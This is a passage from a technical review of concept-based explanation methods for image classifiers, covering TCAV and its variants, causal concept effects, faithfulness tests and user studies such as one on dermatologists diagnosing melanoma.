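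The preprint also describes a test of whether a probe dataset suits a classifier. The test replaces the classifier's final layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer can use every activation, not just a list of concepts, so its accuracy indicates how much of the classifier's behaviour the probe images can reveal. It matched the original predictions for 75.7% of the images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. In a similar test on a bird classifier, using images much like its training images, it matched 89.3%.

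### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

In a second experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well networks recognise concepts and classes. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a ResNet-18. They measured recognition by average precision, which summarises a detector's precision over all thresholds. Because rare things otherwise get lower values, they adjusted the measure as if every concept were as rare as a class. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

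The gap also appeared in the explanations of individual classes. "Bathroom" had an average precision of 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that interpretable basis decomposition ranked highest for it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). If a network recognises bathrooms much better than bathtubs, it seems unlikely to identify a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore treat learnability as a necessary condition for a correct explanation.

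That goes too far, because a classifier can combine several weak signs into a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, because the scene classifier trained all its layers to recognise scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of finished activations. (Taking the activations from the scene classifier instead made no significant difference.)

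The result matters more for presence scores than for what the classifier uses. If bathtubs are as rare as the adjusted measure assumes, a detector with an average precision of 11.1% will often report a bathtub where there is none, even if the classifier makes good use of the same weak signal. Many similar false reports later appeared in the bird benchmark.

### Why layers disagree

Researchers also have to choose a layer. They can't compare vectors from different layers entry by entry, because each layer has its own neurons, but they can compare the vectors' effects. *Explaining Explainability* defines two vectors for a concept as consistent if, for every input, adding one to the earlier layer's activations and running the network up to the later layer gives the same result as adding the other to the later layer's activations.

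A single non-linear neuron can prevent any one vector in a later layer from matching the effect of a vector in an earlier layer on every picture. Suppose a neuron in the later layer outputs the first activation of the earlier layer minus 2, or 0 if that is negative. For a picture whose first activation is 3, adding 1 to that activation raises the neuron's output from 1 to 2. For a picture whose first activation is 0.5, the output stays at 0. A matching vector in the later layer would have to add 1 to the neuron's output for the first picture and 0 for the second, which no single vector can do.

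The choice of layer also matters, because early layers mostly respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects. A "striped" vector from an early layer and one from a late layer could both separate the striped probe pictures from the others, but respond differently to new pictures. The early one might respond to any set of parallel lines, including a fence, while the late one might respond mainly to striped animals.

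He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose merging the vectors from all layers into one global vector. They do this in three stages:

1. For each layer, a small network learns to compress concept vectors to a common length and to expand them again.
2. Another network learns to bring the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and to keep them apart from vectors computed between two random sets of pictures.
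3. A third network merges the vectors for a concept into one. Its training penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores and, with a smaller weight, departures from the vectors it started with.

Expanding the merged vector again gives a version for each layer. He and colleagues tested the result with TCAV, whose score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. Each cell in this table gives the average score for the class "zebra" over the layers, with the standard deviation in brackets, before and after merging:

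| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) → 0.70 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.07) → 0.60 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.15) → 0.60 (0.02) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) → 0.50 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.05) → 0.60 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.10) → 0.63 (0.03) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) → 0.37 (0.02) | 0.47 (0.06) → 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.13) → 0.41 (0.02) |

After merging, the scores vary much less across layers, especially in GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2. But the third stage trains the vectors to agree, so the smaller spread shows that the training worked, not that the scores are more accurate. He and colleagues also say that merging stops irrelevant concepts from getting high scores. This is true in GoogLeNet, where the score for "zigzagged" falls to 0.50. But "zigzagged" still ties with "striped" in ResNet50V2 and scores slightly higher in MobileNetV2.

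Merging can also hide real differences between layers. If early layers respond to any parallel lines and later ones to striped animals, a single number for "striped" describes neither response. The evidence that the merged vectors find the right thing is heatmaps for a few examples, where the highlighted area follows the zebra's body more closely. To decide whether a concept is in a photograph, it seems safer to keep the layers separate and choose the one whose scores are most accurate on labelled pictures.

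### Deliberately altered examples

Whoever supplies the concept examples can alter them to change the explanation without changing the classifier. He et al. tried a known attack of this kind on the concept "dotted". Its TCAV score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet rose from 0.52 to 0.96, which would make dots look like one of the main reasons for the label. Using the merged vector weakened the attack but did not stop it. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.49 in that layer, and the average over all layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

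Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate another attack on these scores and describe it as a worst case. Neither experiment shows how often anyone would carry out such an attack in practice, but an auditor who gets both the classifier and the concept examples from the company that built the classifier can't rule one out.

### Checks for each source of variation

The checks that follow from these results catch different problems, so passing one of them doesn't make the others unnecessary:

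- Redrawing the negative examples from the same pool and recomputing the vector shows whether there are too few of them. It can't reveal a bias in the pool itself, because every sample would share it.
- Resampling the concept examples at the same time shows whether there are too few of those. The results also provide an interval for each picture's score. With 50 pictures in each group, the 95% interval for the picture that scored +1 runs from about −0.25 to 2.25. It includes 0, so the data don't settle whether the picture counts as striped. With 500 unstriped pictures, the interval is about 0.1 to 1.9.
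- Taking the negatives from a second, different pool would catch the change from (2, 0) to (2, −2). If the answer for a picture depends on the pool, the explanation should state what the concept was compared with.
- Training a new final layer on the probe images to reproduce the classifier's predictions catches a probe dataset that differs too much from the training data. It requires no concept labels.
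- Scoring the same pictures at several layers catches conclusions that hold at only one of them. Choosing the layer before looking at the photograph in question prevents researchers from picking the one that gives the answer they expected.
- Comparing the vectors of related concepts, as *Explaining Explainability* recommends, can reveal that a vector labelled "striped" also stands for something else, such as "red".
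- Testing the scores on held-out pictures from the classifier's actual task, with independent concept labels, catches a vector that is stable but wrong, whether the cause is biased negatives, an unsuitable layer or altered examples. With 100 such pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is still about 8 percentage points either way.

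## Does the classifier use the concepts it encodes?

An accurate presence score shows that a layer encodes a concept, but not that the classifier uses it. Researchers can test for use by slightly changing the activations, changing the concept in the input, or deleting the concept from the activations.

### Nudging the activations: TCAV

The best-known test is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It adds a tiny amount of the concept vector to a picture's activations and measures how fast the class score changes. This rate is the directional derivative

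S = ∇g(a) · v

where v is the concept vector rescaled to length 1, g(a) is the class score as a function of the activations, and ∇g(a) is its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If the score is twice the first activation plus the second, the gradient is (2, 1), and the derivative along v = (1, 0) is 2.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. The size of S doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept that raises the class score by a negligible amount in every picture gets the maximum of 1. In the last layer before the output, each class score is a weighted sum, so the gradient is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

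Any set of pictures gives a vector, even if the set is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as negatives. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Random directions average 0.5 because every direction that raises the class score has an opposite that lowers it. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

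The test has two weaknesses. With 500 repetitions, even a small difference is statistically significant. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 passes easily. The test also can't detect a bias in the pool of negatives, like any check that redraws them from a single pool.

The stripes example shows what such a bias can do. The vector (2, 0) separated striped from unstriped pictures with 84% accuracy, so the layer encodes stripes. Suppose the classifier has a class "daylight" whose score equals the second activation, which tracks brightness. The gradient is (0, 1), and the derivative along (2, 0) is

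2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

so the classifier doesn't use stripes for this class. When the unstriped pictures came from a brighter collection, the vector was (2, −2), and the derivative is

2 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2

(or −0.71 after rescaling the vector to length 1). Stripes now seem to count against "daylight", although the classifier hasn't changed. The apparent influence comes entirely from the choice of negative examples.

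TCAV can also miss a concept that the classifier does use. Suppose a later neuron passes on the first activation only up to 1. If a picture has a first activation of 3, a tiny step doesn't change the neuron's output, so the derivative is 0. But setting the activation to 0 would lower the output by 1.

### Captions written into the pictures

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose use of concepts they could check. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. At a noise level of 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures. Each network could learn to classify the pictures by the object, the caption, or both.

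Tests on pictures without captions showed whether each network relied on the image or the caption. A network should stay accurate on these pictures if it relied on the image, but not if it relied on the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image. For cucumbers, some relied on the image and others on the caption. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cucumbers, the score of the image concept and the accuracy without captions both rose with the noise level.

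This is good evidence that TCAV can work when the concepts are easy to separate. Kim and colleagues learned the caption vector from pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the vector could hardly have captured the cab. Water and flamingos are not separated in this way in photographs.

### Replacing votes with probabilities: α-TCAV

For both "daylight" vectors, the standard TCAV score is 0, because it counts only positive derivatives. The score is therefore the same for a concept with no influence and one with a negative influence. In practice, the vector for stripes would never be exactly (2, 0). One sample of pictures might give (2.1, 0.1) and another (1.9, −0.1), which would change the TCAV score from 1 to 0. More pictures would make these errors smaller, but their sign would still be random.

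Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *α-TCAV*. They replace each picture's yes-or-no vote with

Φ(κ × S / τ)

where τ is the standard error of S, which reflects the uncertainty in the concept vector, and Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A derivative of exactly 0 gives 0.5. The constant κ controls how sharply the vote moves away from 0.5. With κ = 1, the result is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for any value.

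With 50 pictures in each group and the variances used before, τ is 0.2 for the "daylight" class. The vector (2.1, 0.1) has a derivative of 0.1, which gives Φ(0.5) = 0.69 instead of 1, and (1.9, −0.1) gives 0.31 instead of 0. A smaller κ gives more cautious votes. Schnoor and colleagues choose it to match the average that researchers would get by splitting their examples into several batches and computing a vector from each. For a concept with no influence, their model implies these standard deviations for one picture's vote:

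| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Standard TCAV | 0.50 |
| Average over five batches | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five batches | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.29 |

These figures don't fall as the number of examples grows, because τ shrinks along with the errors in S. With κ = 1, the vote for a concept with no influence is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so one in ten such votes exceeds 0.9. The new score is less erratic than the old one, but a single high value is still weak evidence that the classifier uses the concept.

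Another test of the method used bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species, three versions of the network and 250 redrawn vectors per setting. Scores from standard TCAV varied the most, and those from the matched version varied the least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the method's main benefit is a better sense of how uncertain each score is.

The bird experiment also shows a problem that smoothing can't solve. Schnoor and colleagues computed a reference vector for each attribute in two ways, once from all photographs together and once by comparing photographs with and without the attribute within each species. The share of photographs with a positive derivative could differ considerably between the two vectors. The pooled vector may partly reflect which species have the attribute, just as (2, −2) partly reflects brightness. For (2, −2), the derivative of −2 is ten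 standard errors below 0, so α-TCAV would report a negative influence with near certainty.

### Changing the concept in the input

Changing the concept itself avoids the need for a concept vector. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the classifier's output for image I and E is the average over images. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to present (1) or absent (0) and leaves everything else as it was. Merely comparing pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't would mix in everything that tends to accompany it.

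One simple test uses pictures of a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation and the concept is its colour, so researchers can change the concept without changing anything else. In one experiment, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction didn't change when a bar was recoloured. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. This may be because most of the red examples were horizontal, so a vector that points towards red also points towards horizontal.

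They repeated the comparison with photographs of bathrooms and showers, in which they pasted the same object at a fixed place. (They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse. With more distinct classes, the networks ignored the object.) The first column gives the share of pictures with the concept in each of the two classes:

| Concept | True effect | Estimated effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
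|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object in room, 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object in room, 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Object in room, 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the concepts' importance, but the columns use different scales. TCAV measures how often a concept raises the score, so a TCAV value of 1.00 doesn't contradict a true effect of 0.58. The clear failure is in the first row, where colour has no effect but TCAV is well above its neutral value of 0.5.

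Goyal and colleagues use the "estimated effect" when nobody can change the picture exactly. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and generates pictures from such codes. They give it the class and the concept as additional inputs. To estimate the effect, they generate two pictures from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's outputs.

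A variant uses an autoencoder to encode an individual photograph, switch the concept and generate the counterpart. One classifier had learned to tell women from men in a dataset where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one photograph, its probability for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the autoencoder removed the glasses. With a classifier trained on a 60% to 40% split, the probability for another photograph fell only from 0.94 to 0.92.

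This variant directly answers the question about one photograph, but it was less reliable in some tests. For the 99% / 1% splits, it estimated 0.30 for the bars and 0.35 for the rooms, about half the true effects. It was much more accurate for coloured digits.

Both versions depend on the autoencoder changing only the concept. It is trained on the same biased pictures as the classifier, so when it is used to add a bicycle, it may also add a car. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks, though an autoencoder that passes both can still add the car. Switching the class itself should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless label assigned at random should have none (the effect was 0.003 in their test).

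For text, people can make the change by hand. In a restaurant review, someone could replace "the soup was superb" with "the soup was dreadful", and the effect of that edit is the difference between the classifier's two outputs. *CEBaB* (2022) used crowdworkers to help build a benchmark for estimating the causal effects of real-world concepts on language models. Editing by hand avoids a generator's mistakes, but it doesn't remove correlations. If the rest of the review praises the chef, hardly anyone would write the edited version.

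Changing the input also tests the whole classifier rather than one layer. If removing the water lowers the flamingo score, the classifier responds to water, but the effect may not depend on the direction the probe found.

### When changing one concept changes others

The definition of CaCE assumes that one can change a concept while all the others stay the same. This assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as "day" and "night", and it can be unrealistic when one concept causes another. For example, making a face older normally makes the hair greyer. Whether to count the greyer hair as part of the effect of age depends on the question being asked.

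*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice explicit. It combines the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a way to turn concepts into pictures. If the causal model has an arrow from age to grey hair, changing the age also changes the hair, but changing the hair does not change the age.

The probability of sufficiency measures a concept's influence as the chance that adding the concept would produce the prediction when both the concept and the prediction are absent. Suppose none of 100 photographs shows water and the classifier already calls 60 of them "flamingo". If adding water changes the answer to "flamingo" for 30 of the other 40 and leaves the 60 unchanged, the probability of sufficiency is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The average effect is lower, 30 / 100 = 0.30, because it also counts the 60 photographs already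 called "flamingo".

The accuracy of the answer depends on the causal model, which people have to supply from their knowledge of the subject. When they know only part of the model, the framework can give a range for the probability instead of a single value. Bjøru and colleagues assume that the concepts have no hidden common causes, which is doubtful for concepts as closely linked as flamingos and lagoons.

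### Deleting a concept from the activations

The deletion tests in the PCX experiments switched off channels inside the network and measured how far the class score fell. Kumar and Ahuja describe other ways to delete a concept, by covering its pixels with grey, filling them in with plausible background, setting weights to zero, or setting the concept's value to zero and rebuilding the activations.

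One objection to deletion tests is that it is unclear what counts as deletion. Covering a fire hydrant with a grey patch of the same shape leaves its outline visible. Similarly, setting an activation to zero needn't make the concept absent. Suppose the first activation is always 3 for striped pictures and 1 for unstriped ones, and the second is always 1. A class score equals the second activation, minus three points for every unit by which the first is below 1. Striped and unstriped pictures both score 1, so stripes make no difference. But setting the first activation to 0, a value no real picture produces, lowers the score to −2, so stripes wrongly appear important in the deletion test.

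Overlapping concepts make this worse. A photograph that shows water but no lake might have activations (3, 0), three times the water vector (1, 0). Removing its component along the lake vector, (1, 1), leaves (1.5, −1.5). This removes half of the water and creates a negative activation, which is impossible in a layer that sets negative values to zero. If the flamingo score is twice the first activation plus the second, it falls from 6 to 1.5, so the test attributes three quarters of the score to a lake that isn't in the photograph.

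Replacing the concept's value with one taken from a real picture without the concept would be less disruptive than zeroing it. But if nearly all flamingo photographs show water, the combination of flamingo features and dry ground will still be unusual for the network.

Kumar and Ahuja also cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature. They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and leave them out of their own comparison. Rejecting these tests may go too far when comparing two rankings, since the same unnatural activations affect both. But they may not affect both equally, which is another reason not to read much into small differences such as those in the PCX experiments.

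### Completeness: are the concepts enough?

A set of concepts is complete if the classifier's output can be computed from the concept scores alone. Kůr and colleagues measure a set's incompleteness as the smallest root mean square error that any function of its scores can achieve in reproducing the output.

No one can try every function, but we can get an upper limit on this error by rebuilding the activations from the concept scores and running the rest of the original network on them. The difference between the resulting output and the original output is the upper limit, because the best possible function can't do worse. In experiments with ResNet-50, replacing the rest of the network with one trained on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%, so using the original network came close to the best result found.

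A set of concepts can be complete without showing what the classifier uses. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows this indirectly by analysing the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020. For a single yes-or-no concept and two classes, the score's main term equals the best accuracy possible when guessing the classifier's answer from the concept alone. In the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, "water" would score 95% even for a perfect classifier that ignores the background.

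Feng and colleagues link completeness to sufficiency and TCAV to necessity, but their measures of both describe how often concepts and predictions occur together. They measure a concept's necessity by how often it is present when the classifier predicts the class. Their proof for TCAV also needs strict conditions. It uses a version of TCAV that averages the derivatives instead of counting the positive ones, and it covers only the last layer. To keep the error below 0.1, the classifier must predict the class only when the activations point within about 3 degrees of the class weights.

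Random concept vectors can be complete too, as in the earlier example where two arbitrary scores reproduced the flamingo score. A failed completeness test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a set of concepts can't reproduce the output, it is missing something that matters.

Researchers also ask whether the individual concepts' contributions add up to the prediction. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to calculate a concept's contribution. Insertion adds the concept to an empty explanation, occlusion removes it from the full one, and gradient-times-input multiplies its value by the slope of the class score. All three give the same result if the score is a weighted sum of the concepts.

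The three methods can disagree when the score isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the score is water plus feathers minus 1, with a minimum of 0. With 2 units of water and 1 of feathers, the score is 2. Insertion assigns 1 to water and 0 to feathers, for a total of 1. The other two methods assign 2 to water and 1 to feathers, for a total of 3.

Even when the contributions add up perfectly, their total is the score the network computes from the rebuilt activations, which can differ from its original score. In the earlier example where water was the only concept, they would add up to 6, although the original flamingo score was 8.

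### Can the explanation reproduce the output?

Kumar and Ahuja turn this idea into a stricter test of faithfulness, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). For every class, SURF multiplies each concept's value by its importance, adds up the results, and compares the sum with the classifier's own score. A reader shown the concepts and their importances would presumably combine them the same way. SURF doesn't train anything, so a powerful extra network can't make a poor explanation look good.

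The error in probabilities is half the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities and those the explanation implies. If the classifier gives "flamingo" 0.9 and "stork" 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

The researchers checked SURF on explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation of a final layer is the layer's own weights, with each class's weights as its concept vector and their length as its importance. On a ResNet-50 that classifies pictures of objects from the Caltech-101 dataset, SURF's error was 0 for this explanation, 0.862 when they randomised the importances, and 0.883 when they randomised the vectors as well.

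Two older tests failed this check. One rebuilds the activations and passes them to the original layer without using the importances, so its error stayed at 0 even when the importances were random. The other trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. In one version, its predictions matched the classifier's top class for 9% of pictures with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with a completely random one.

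Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts, with five concepts per class. ICE and CRAFT split activations into non-negative parts, CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, and ConceptSHAP looks for vectors that preserve the classifier's accuracy. MCD and HU-MCD give each concept several dimensions, and sparse autoencoders learn features of which only a few are active at a time. The results for the same ResNet-50 were:

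| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |

Five of the methods nearly always reproduce the top class, but even the best one puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. When predicting face attributes, MCD got 96.6% of the attributes right and the sparse autoencoder got 81.9%. When estimating age, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average.

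Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Part of the error comes from testing most of the methods on something they weren't built to do. These methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so the flamingo concepts won't necessarily give a sensible flamingo score for a picture of a chair. An explanation of why a picture is a flamingo could be useful without getting the chair scores right, but it couldn't explain why the classifier preferred "flamingo" to "stork".

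The study covers only discovered concepts and only the final layer, where the class scores are weighted sums. Researchers could run the same calculation on human-defined concepts. A perfect result would not show that the concepts mean anything to people. The perfect explanation in the check consists of one direction per class, so the only reason it gives for the label "flamingo" is that the picture looks like a flamingo.

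### Whose decision does a bottleneck model explain?

Readers can see exactly which concept scores led to a post-hoc concept bottleneck model's answer, but that answer comes from a new classifier, which uses the original network's activations but not its final layer. Kumar and Ahuja accordingly distinguish bottleneck models, which are meant to replace the original model, from methods that explain it. Kůr and colleagues classify post-hoc bottleneck models as explainable by design.

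A bottleneck model and the original classifier can agree for different reasons. Suppose one activation tracks water, another tracks pink plumage, and the original's flamingo score equals the plumage activation. A bottleneck model whose only concept is water must predict the class from the water activation. If the two activations are equal in every training photograph, it can reproduce all of the original's answers on those photographs. Its explanation, "water", correctly describes the bottleneck model but not the original, which uses only plumage. A flamingo on dry ground, with a water activation of 0 and a plumage activation of 3, would reveal the difference, because only the original would recognise it.

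The bottleneck model and the original network often give different answers. In the bird benchmark, the bottleneck model's accuracy was 16.3 percentage points lower than the original network's, so the two must have disagreed on at least that share of the photographs. In those cases, an explanation of the bottleneck model's answer can't explain the original network's. Similarly, "white throat" contributed to the bottleneck model's redstart prediction, but this doesn't show whether the original network, with its own final layer, relied on a white throat.

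Training the bottleneck model on the original's predictions instead of the true labels would reduce the disagreement, but the water example shows that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Replacing the original with the bottleneck model avoids this problem, because the explanations then describe the classifier that makes the decisions. However, users would have to accept its lower accuracy.

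## Do these explanations help people find a classifier's errors?

People have used concept explanations to find and repair errors that affect a whole class, at least when the wrong concept looked out of place. There is much less evidence that they help people notice a single wrong prediction, because few studies have asked participants to do that. Many have tested something easier, such as whether people recognise a concept or like an explanation.

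### Recognising a concept

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested whether people can recognise discovered concepts. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts the pictures of a class into segments and groups those that the network represents similarly, with each group forming a concept. The researchers compared HU-MCD with MCD, the method it extends, and with ACE, an older method that also groups segments.

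The 41 participants answered five questions per method. In each question, they saw a picture with one region highlighted, next to five sets of example images that each represented a different concept from the same class. They had to choose the set that the region belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Participants called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% of MCD's and 46% of ACE's. However, they matched MCD's concepts less accurately than ACE's. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class often look alike, so people can recognise each one but not tell them apart.

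A person could do this task perfectly without noticing a classifier error. One concept HU-MCD found for the class "tailed frog" consists of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs. Participants only had to match hands with hands, and did not have to judge whether hands are a good reason to classify an image as a tailed frog.

### Rating an explanation

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that people can only judge what they can see. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, collected ratings for PCBM-ReD, a post-hoc bottleneck model that finds directions in CLIP's activations and uses language models to name them. Each of 39 volunteers saw ten pictures with the predicted class and the top concepts. They rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5:

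- The concepts are visually identifiable.
- The explanation "faithfully" describes the image. (This is about whether the concepts are in the picture, not about the classifier's computation.)
- There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction.

PCBM-ReD got higher ratings overall than LaBo, a method whose concepts come from a language model that isn't given the training images. It did worse on food pictures, probably because processed ingredients are hard to describe by their appearance.

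The volunteers could check the first two statements against the picture. For example, one explanation for a foxglove included "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which a photograph cannot show. But they could not see the classifier's calculation, so for the third statement they could only judge whether the concept sounded like a sensible reason. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility. If a classifier uses the lagoon to recognise flamingos, "long pink legs" will probably get a better rating than "water", although "water" is the correct explanation.

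PCBM-ReD has a step that could make this worse. A language model scores the candidate concepts, giving lower scores to "shortcuts" such as descriptions of the background, and the method drops concepts with low scores. Ratings were higher with this filter than without it. But for the lagoon classifier, the filter might remove "water" from the vocabulary. The bottleneck model could still rely on the lagoon through other concept vectors that overlap with water, but its explanations would no longer mention water.

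The study couldn't have measured error detection in any case, because Gong and colleagues only showed pictures that the models had classified correctly.

### Keeping track of many concepts

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 online participants the harder task of predicting a scene classifier's output. Three groups saw ten images each and marked which concepts were present, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The study's web page used these marks to compute an explanation score for each of four classes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

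| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, a prediction counts as correct if the participant's marks give the highest score to the class the classifier chose. If participants had marked every concept correctly, all their predictions would have been correct, because the researchers only used images whose true concept labels lead to the classifier's answer. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore made more than a third of the predictions wrong.

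The advantage over example images was at most five percentage points. Participants' results varied much more, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If each group had about 31 people, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but this limit comes mostly from what people preferred. When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The recognition results give no specific reason to set the limit at 32, because people missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when there were eight, and nobody had to mark more than 32.

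Still, the results count against explanations that use all 112 bird concepts or the hundreds of concepts in Broden. A reader can notice that an explanation wrongly reports an "embankment" only if they can tell whether the picture shows one.

### Removing what looks wrong

Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can find errors. They trained post-hoc bottleneck models for nine situations in which a misleading feature accompanied one class. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but no test picture of a keyboard did. The 30 participants, all machine learning researchers or practitioners, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those that made no sense to them. They didn't know what the misleading feature was, and they learned how accurate the models were only after finishing all nine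 situations.

Removing a concept sets its weight for that class to 0. Suppose the keyboard score is 2 times the "keys" score plus 3 times the "cat" score, and a keyboard without a cat scores 1 for "keys" and −1 for "cat". The missing cat subtracts 3 from the score of the correct class, which is then 2 − 3 = −1. Removing "cat" from the keyboard class raises the score to 2.

The study compared the participants' choices with removing the same number of concepts at random, and with two methods that use information from the test situation. One removes whichever concept improves test accuracy most, one concept at a time. The other retrains the model on pictures from the new situation. The table gives the accuracy on the affected class, in percent, for the plain bottleneck model and for the hybrid that adds a second model trained on the raw activations:

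| Change to the model | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Random removal | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Removal by participants | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Removal guided by test accuracy | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Retraining | 82.4 | 85.6 |

With the plain model, participants achieved about half the gain from retraining and more than 80% of the gain from guided removal. They took an average of 34 seconds per model. Each of the 30 participants improved average accuracy across the nine situations, though only eight improved it in every one. Removing concepts at random made the models slightly worse, so the gain came from choosing the right concepts.

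The hybrid can be harder to fix because its second model may still use the cat after someone removes the concept. In a separate experiment without participants, the researchers removed the concept they knew was misleading and rescaled the other weights. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points for the plain model but by only 5.8 for the hybrid.

This is good evidence that people can act on a concept explanation, but the task made that easy. A cat stands out in a list of reasons for calling something a keyboard because the two are unrelated. Water would be harder to catch in a list for flamingos, because it belongs in any description of them, and many people would leave it in even if the classifier ignored the bird. Every model also had a planted fault, so the study doesn't show how often people would damage a sound model by removing useful concepts. The study also didn't compare concepts with other kinds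 of help, such as looking through the training pictures of keyboards, where people would have noticed the cats too.

### Diagnosing skin cancer with concepts

The most relevant evidence on individual decisions comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), in which 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. In the first phase, they saw the classifier's diagnosis without an explanation. In the second, they diagnosed the same images again, this time with an explanation that named characteristics dermatologists use and showed where these appeared in the image.

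Average accuracy was 79.9% in the first phase and 82.7% in the second. The difference is statistically significant, but it is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. Among the 25 who took part under more controlled conditions, the gain of 2.3 points was not significant, possibly because the group was small.

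An earlier study by the same research group found no significant improvement from explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest this may be because the earlier classifier was less accurate, participants had additional tasks, and they saw every characteristic the classifier predicted, including uncertain ones. The new study showed only the most confident explanation, which fits the finding that people handle short lists better.

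The explanations always came second, so some of the gain could come from looking at the same images twice. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because research on radiologists suggests that doctors remember few of the images they have seen, but a second look can help even someone who doesn't remember the first.

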